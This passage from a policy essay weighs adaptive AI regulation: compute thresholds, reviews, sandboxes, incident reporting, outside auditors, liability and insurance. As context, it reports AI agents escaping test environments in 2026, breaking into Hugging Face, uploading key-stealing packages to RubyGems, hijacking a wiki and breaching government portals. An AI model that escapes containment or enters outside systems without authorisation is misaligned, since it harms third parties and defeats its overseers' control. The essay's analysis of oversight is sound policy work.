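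One remedy is to let an agency change a rule's threshold. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its training-compute threshold, and to add other indicators, through a *delegated act*. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. This power addresses uncertainty about the technical route to advanced AI but not about the form it will take. Winter and Bullock note that the Commission cannot use it to switch from regulating models to regulating, say, companies.

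The Commission does not appear to have used this power. The threshold is still 10²⁵ operations, as it was when the Act entered into force in August 2024. If training efficiency has tripled every year since then, a developer can now reach the same capability with about a thirteenth of the computing. The power to amend is of little use until the Commission decides which models it wants to cover. It should lower the threshold if it wants to keep covering models with that capability, but it should probably raise it if it wants to cover only the most capable models of the day, because leading developers now train with more computing.

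California chose a compulsory annual review. The first is due by 1 January 2027, so the requirement has not yet led to any change. Legislators didn't wait for it before introducing AB 1, which would cut the threshold tenfold. A review can consider all four gaps in knowledge, including ones nobody had noticed when the law passed. Its main limitation is that a year is a long time at the present pace of progress. The first full evaluation of the AI Act is not due until August 2029. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) suggests quarterly or half-yearly reviews for public bodies that use AI, with compulsory examination of incidents and near misses.

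### Expiry dates and supervised trials

An expiry date protects against a law that turns out to be useless or harmful, because the law lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. This helps when they don't know what effects the technology or the law will have. But they still have to guess when enough evidence will be available, and the deadline doesn't produce that evidence.

American experience with sunset clauses is discouraging. Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The remaining powers lapsed in 2020 after Congress and President Trump failed to agree on another extension. Thirty-six states also adopted sunset laws from 1976 onward, requiring legislators to renew agencies periodically, but about a third had repealed or suspended these laws by 1990. Texas kept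 its system, gave it a permanent staff to review agencies, and has abolished dozens of agencies. The Texan example suggests that expiry dates work better if somebody has the job of preparing the renewal decision.

A *regulatory sandbox* is meant to produce evidence directly. A company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, and both learn how the rules apply to it. The AI Act requires every EU member state to provide one. Authorities may not fine participants who follow the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but participants remain liable for harm to others.

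Sandboxes are good for learning about the ordinary effects of a product, such as whether software that screens job applicants treats people fairly. They reveal much less about rare disasters, which a small trial will probably not produce, or about systems more capable than the one being tested. They may also be unsafe places to test the most capable models, since the break-ins of 2026 began in test environments that developers believed were closed.

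Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Cornelli and colleagues found that participating firms raised about 15% more capital than similar firms. This is good evidence that sandboxes help firms attract investors, but it doesn't show whether the sandbox led the regulator to write better rules.

### Whether planned review works

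In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen surveyed American environmental, health and safety programmes, looking for rules that are revised as evidence improves. They counted a programme as planned adaptation only if it committed in advance to reconsidering its rules and also worked to produce new evidence for that review. Few programmes did both. Air-quality standards and the investigation of aircraft accidents were among the better examples.

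Even air quality regulation has a mixed record. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged for 30 years, although evidence that low doses harm children kept accumulating. It cut the limit tenfold in 2008, after an environmental group sued and a court imposed a deadline. Critics of adaptive regulation can reasonably cite this delay as evidence that agencies don't update their rules. But the review requirement also gave the group grounds to sue, and without that requirement the old limit might have lasted longer.

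Aviation has a different safeguard. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, while a separate agency writes the rules and must answer each recommendation within 90 days. The investigators therefore have no rules of their own to defend. An AI law could similarly have one body measure the indicator and another set the threshold. It could also lower the threshold by a set amount each year unless the agency publishes reasons for keeping it. A legislature that expects training efficiency to triple every year could lower the threshold by two thirds annually. If the agency then neglected the threshold, the rule would become too strict, which companies would quickly point out, rather than ceasing to cover anything.

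These precedents come from fields where the danger changed slowly. A thirty-year delay in regulating lead did great harm, but a court could still correct it. Nobody has tested planned adaptation on a technology whose abilities might grow tenfold between annual reviews.

### Certainty and democratic control

Companies complain that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. Skladany argues nearly the opposite, that adaptive laws provide stability because developers know in advance what will happen if their models improve. Both can be right, because a published threshold with a stated consequence makes the law more predictable, but a power to change that threshold makes it less so. A notice period would help. For instance, a new threshold could apply only to training that starts at least three months later, although models would keep improving in the meantime.

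*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) goes further and argues that some legal uncertainty is necessary. The AI Act states many duties in general terms, so companies, auditors and authorities have to work out together what those terms mean in practice. A company might have to decide, for example, which test shows that its software is accurate enough. Authorities and standards bodies can pass on its experience as evidence to the Commission, which can then revise the detailed rules. If legislators had fixed the test at the start, companies would have had less reason to look for a better one.

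This argument is persuasive for duties that allow several reasonable methods, but it is theoretical, and the process it describes is incomplete. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues acknowledge that the technical standards companies need are still missing and that uncertainty makes some companies hesitate to invest. They defend that uncertainty only "within reasonable bounds". Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with broad principles assumes that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, but a small company may not be able to. The argument also does not extend to criminal bans, because it would be unfair to imprison someone under a rule whose meaning the regulator was still working out.

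The remaining objection is that elected representatives lose control when officials can redefine whom a law covers. Winter and Bullock concede that agencies are less accountable than legislatures. They would limit what agencies can change and keep the agencies under congressional and White House supervision. Earlier drafts of California's SB 1047 would have let an agency update the definition of a covered model. The legislature removed that power when it added the cost threshold that DeepSeek's V3 would soon fall below.

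Elected politicians have the final say in both the European and Californian systems. If they do nothing, the Commission's new threshold takes effect in Europe, while California keeps its old one. The European default suits a fast-moving technology better because a busy or divided legislature cannot block a correction by failing to vote. Congress could not copy this default exactly because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a new law, which normally needs the president's signature. In a federal AI statute, Congress would therefore have to control the agency mainly through limits set at the start, such as a range within which officials may move the threshold.

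## Duties to disclose, liability and insurance

An agency that can change a regulatory threshold still has to find out what the newest models do, and developers learn this first. Lawmakers can require developers to share what they know. They can also make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which gives those best placed to judge a danger a reason to avoid it. A legislature can do either without predicting when advanced AI will arrive or what it will look like. But developers don't know the future either, and a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

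### What a report is worth

Information is worth obtaining only if it could change a decision. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to pause a model. Pausing causes a loss of 10 on an invented scale, whether or not the model is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100. The developer's report contains a warning 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% if it is harmless.

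If the regulator puts the chance of danger at 5% and has no report, it will release the model, for an expected loss of 5. With the report, it sees a warning 13.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1). A warning raises the chance of danger to about 30%, so the regulator pauses the model. The expected loss falls to 2.35, with 1.35 from the pauses and 1 from the dangerous models that the report misses, so the report is worth 2.65.

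| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without the report | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 5 | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| 20% | Pause | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | Pause | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If a regulator initially puts the chance of danger at 0.5%, a warning in the report raises that estimate only to about 4%, which is too low to justify a pause. If the regulator starts at 50%, a report without a warning lowers the estimate only to 18%, which is still too high for release. The report can change the decision only if the regulator's initial estimate is between about 1.4% and 33%.

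The information would be worth nothing in any row of the table if the regulator could not pause the model. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, has no such power. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the act's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing how they manage risk and public bodies checking their claims. The reports can therefore be useful only if legislators read them and act in time.

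### What developers have to tell

Besides requiring large developers to publish information and report incidents, SB 53 makes them send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). The assessments cover models that a company uses internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. The California Legislature exempted the assessments, incident reports and employees' warnings from the state's public records law. Confidentiality makes it less risky for a company to be candid, but it also stops independent researchers from finding mistakes that a small state office misses.

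New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Members of the public can also report incidents, and a report must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model (IRMI). Legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection from the final text (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

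Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. In most cases they also have to let qualified outsiders evaluate the model.

| Duty | Gap it narrows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Impact: which dangers the company tests for | Dangers that nobody has thought to test for |
| Confidential report on internal use | Arrival: what exists before release | When the next large advance will come |
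| Incident report | Impact: how systems fail in practice | Failures of systems that nobody has built, or that nobody noticed |
| Whistleblower protection | Arrival and route: plans and results that managers keep quiet | Whatever the staff don't know |
| Outside evaluators | Arrival, route and impact, with less reliance on the company's word | What the next training run will produce |

None of these duties does much about form, since each developer sees only what its own agents do.

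Developers' disclosures can also omit judgments that determine how safe a model appears. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that a developer chooses what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and when to stop testing, but no rule requires it to disclose these as choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. This would help with the evaluation gap, because passing 100 tests means something different if a critic chose the tests than if the developer decided when to stop testing.

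Employees can reveal what a company has left out, but they may fear retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's general whistleblower law does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models, or warnings about a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 partly fills the second gap by protecting disclosures about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But it protects only employees whose work involves such risks, and the danger must fit the act's narrow definition of a catastrophe. An engineer who finds that a model has been secretly hacking small companies can't be sure of protection. European law covers contractors as well as employees, but only when they report a breach of the rules.

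### Incidents that companies may not have had to report

The break-ins of 2026 exposed how little the existing rules on incident reporting cover. Incident reports ought to be the easiest disclosure to enforce, because they concern events that have already happened. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

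New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours in 2027, but they use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. A shorter deadline makes no difference if an incident doesn't have to be reported. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law after the attack, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

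The European rule is broader but less certain. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition was written for AI systems in use, and the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on it expressly excluded the duty on general-purpose models (European Commission 2025).

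Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack qualified as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think it arguably did not, since nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The code of practice gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

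Even if the harm was serious enough, the Act may not have covered the model. Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the attack. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Act does not apply during testing, when the first advanced systems will probably exist.

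OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, but two other cases are less clear. In May, agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software repository, which had to suspend new registrations. Outside researchers later linked the agents to OpenAI. Some packages tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until July. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) gives two possible explanations for the company's silence: it could not find the attack in its own records, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. OpenAI says its agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm an attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the company had filed no formal incident report on the case (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

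In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and left each other about 18,000 posts. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report it. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report and would not give its date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". Nothing was stolen, and the code has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

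Outside researchers discovered both incidents. A duty to report can't produce information the company doesn't have, and a regulator that counts reports may mistake poor monitoring for good behaviour. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents a year and report every one they notice. If one notices 90% and the other 10%, the first will report 18 and the second two, so the more careful developer will look nine times as dangerous.

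The Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An incomplete answer can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

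GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near-miss reports are especially useful when disasters are rare. If a serious accident happened every five years and 100 near misses preceded each one, a regulator that collected near misses would get 20 reports a year instead of one every five years. GovAI also wants developers to preserve records, independent investigators to examine the worst cases, and regulators to try out a safe harbour for companies that report early. American aviation has used a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

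The simplest fix would be to define an incident by what the system did. A rule covering any unauthorised entry into an outside system would have applied to the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to argue about damage. It would also produce many trivial reports, so minor cases would need a short form.

The US federal government has moved towards compulsory reporting without a statute. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in a test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after the practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Speed matters to victims as well as regulators. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month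 before emailing a public inbox to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Unless a law grants access, an outside evaluator needs a company's consent to check what the company says about itself. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like its employees' and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

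OpenAI followed in November. Its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A three-month delay may be harmless for a paper on interpretability, but it could make a finding that bears on whether to pause a model worthless.

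The effect of redaction depends on what it removes. Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of METR's published assessment of its research, saying that other developers could use the evidence to go faster. Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets and lets readers judge how much they are taking on trust. A law could require one with every assessment and have the evaluator send the unredacted assessment to the regulator in confidence.

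Bank examiners have an advantage over METR because a bank can't ask them to leave. AI companies have so far given evaluators access voluntarily, and an evaluator would know that a company could withdraw it if the findings became damaging.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. By contrast, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have delayed its annual audit requirement until 2030 so that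 an auditing industry could grow first, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

An audit can also fail because of who pays for it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental authorities in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. When auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked, they reported far more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A regulator could copy these changes for AI without knowing anything more about the technology. Rechecking would be harder, though, because a second team can measure smoke in an afternoon but may need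 weeks to test a model.

### Making the developer pay

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability works better when a company knows more than the government about the risks it creates. Liability also usually costs less to administer, because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or might never be sued for it.

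Suppose a developer can spend $30 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution reduces expected harm by $50 million, so it is worth buying. A developer that has to pay for all the harm from an accident will buy it to save money, and no official needs to know any of these figures. The incentive can disappear in several ways.

| Developer's position | Expected saving from the precaution | Buys it for $30 million? |
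|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $50 million | Yes |
| Owns only $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| Victims can trace only 40% of such accidents to it | $20 million | No |
| Believes the risk is a tenth of what it is | $5 million | No |

The last row is the least discussed and probably matters most for advanced AI. Liability does not require the regulator to forecast harm, but it depends on the developer's ability to do so. Anthropic recognised its mistake in training Mythos 5 only after release, and the prospect of a lawsuit would not have helped the company identify the wrong choice in advance.

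Harm is already hard to trace. It took four months for researchers to publicly link the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, and they relied on clues such as the letters "oai" in package names. GovAI's proposals for record-keeping and better attribution of agents would therefore strengthen liability as well as reporting. Liability fails completely in a catastrophe that destroys the courts or leaves few people to sue.

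Existing law leaves many people harmed by AI without a claim. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, and Fischer and Presta note that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost its liability provisions before it was enacted. Victims can still sue for negligence, but a court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, which is difficult when the industry has no settled practice. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide this because the developer pays even if it was careful.

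In 2022 the EU proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system had caused harm, but it later withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the summer's incidents. A revised directive on defective products covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it would not have helped a company such as Hugging Face.

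### Punishing the risk of something worse

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil tries to extend liability to disasters that nobody could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, plus punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that the developer had been running a risk too large to insure. The court would set these damages so that the developer paid, on average, for the whole risk it took:

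punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit

Suppose a release has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $100 million. The same flaw also has a 2% chance of causing a smaller accident. The damages after the smaller accident would be $5 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.02). A developer that expected a 2% chance of paying that amount would treat the risk of catastrophe as a cost of $100 million today.

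The break-ins of 2026 are the kind of event Weil has in mind. They did little harm, so ordinary damages would be small, but they suggested how a more capable system could do a great deal. Under Weil's rule, the companies might have had a strong financial reason to check that their test environments were closed.

But under Weil's proposal, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, which is the kind of forecast liability was supposed to avoid. Superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold, and a disagreement of that size would turn damages of $5 billion into $40 billion. Supporters can answer that ordinary damages also rest on an estimate, because they value the uninsurable risk at zero. That is a good argument about how careful companies should be, but it is less reassuring to a defendant whose damages depend on which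 expert the jury believed.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, a $5 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. Weil's rule also helps only if small accidents tend to come before large ones. If a system behaved well until it could do serious harm, there might be no earlier lawsuit.

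### Insurance without a record of losses

Compulsory insurance, which Weil also recommends, addresses the problem of developers with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. The insurer pays up to the limit of the policy, charges riskier companies more, and can refuse to cover a company that ignores its advice. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, cites two cases in which insurers funded safety checks before governments set standards: Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships in the nineteenth century, and Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical devices.

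The precedents are less encouraging for advanced AI than Neely suggests. Ships sank and houses burned often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but there is no such record for AI systems that don't yet exist. Insurance could also weaken the incentive to be careful. In the 1870s the British politician Samuel Plimsoll campaigned against owners who sent overloaded, well-insured ships to sea, and in 1876 Parliament responded by requiring a mark on the hull to show how deeply a ship could be loaded.

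Insurers have almost no past losses from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. If ten developers have each operated for five years without one, that is 50 company-years of data, and the yearly risk per company could still be as high as about 6% (3/50) at 95% confidence. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover for one developer could then be anywhere from near zero to $600 million a year. This range also assumes that next year's models will be no more dangerous than those of the past five years.

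Insurers also have trouble covering losses that happen at the same time. An insurer can cover 1,000 shops against fire with modest reserves because the shops rarely burn on the same day. But if 1,000 clients use the same AI model, one flaw could produce 1,000 claims at once. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Regulators can also learn from such exclusions which risks insurers don't think they can price.

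The nuclear industry faced the same difficulty in the 1950s, when no insurer had seen a large reactor accident. American insurers together offered $60 million of cover per reactor. A 1957 government study estimated worst-case property damage at about $7 billion. The Price-Anderson Act of that year added $500 million of public money and capped liability at a total of $560 million, so victims of a very bad accident would have borne most of the loss. The cap also reduced the owners' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

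Congress later replaced most of the public money with a pool. If one reactor has an accident that exceeds its own insurance, the owners of all the others have to contribute, and the total now comes to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for frontier developers would help under uncertainty because members would pay after an accident, so nobody would have to set the right premium in advance. Each company would also have a reason to complain about a reckless rival, whose practices it may understand better than any official does. However, a pool of five or six companies would be small, and an AI disaster might ruin several of them at once.

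### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose having private firms regulate AI developers. A government sets the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every AI developer has to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and less burdensome methods. The government can withdraw the licence of any regulator that misses the target.

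The plan to license private regulators suits uncertainty about how AI will develop technically, because a private regulator can change its methods without waiting for a new statute and can pay enough to hire people who understand the models. It also leaves elected politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable. But its results are hard to check. Suppose a strict regulator holds its clients' combined risk of catastrophe to 0.1% a year and a lax one allows 1%. After ten years, the strict regulator has about a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lax one still has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). Developers would prefer the lax regulator if it charged less, and as long as its record stayed clean, the government would have no bad result to justify withdrawing its licence. Credit-rating agencies had a similar weakness before 2008, when banks paid for the ratings of their own securities and could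 take their business elsewhere.

A government could measure outcomes within months for frequent harms, such as fraud or leaked data, so a market in private regulators might work well for these. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so the government would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply. The original version of SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025 that did not pass, would have gone further by giving developers a defence against some lawsuits if a private body had certified them. This would have weakened liability by relying on a certificate that nobody yet knew how to check.
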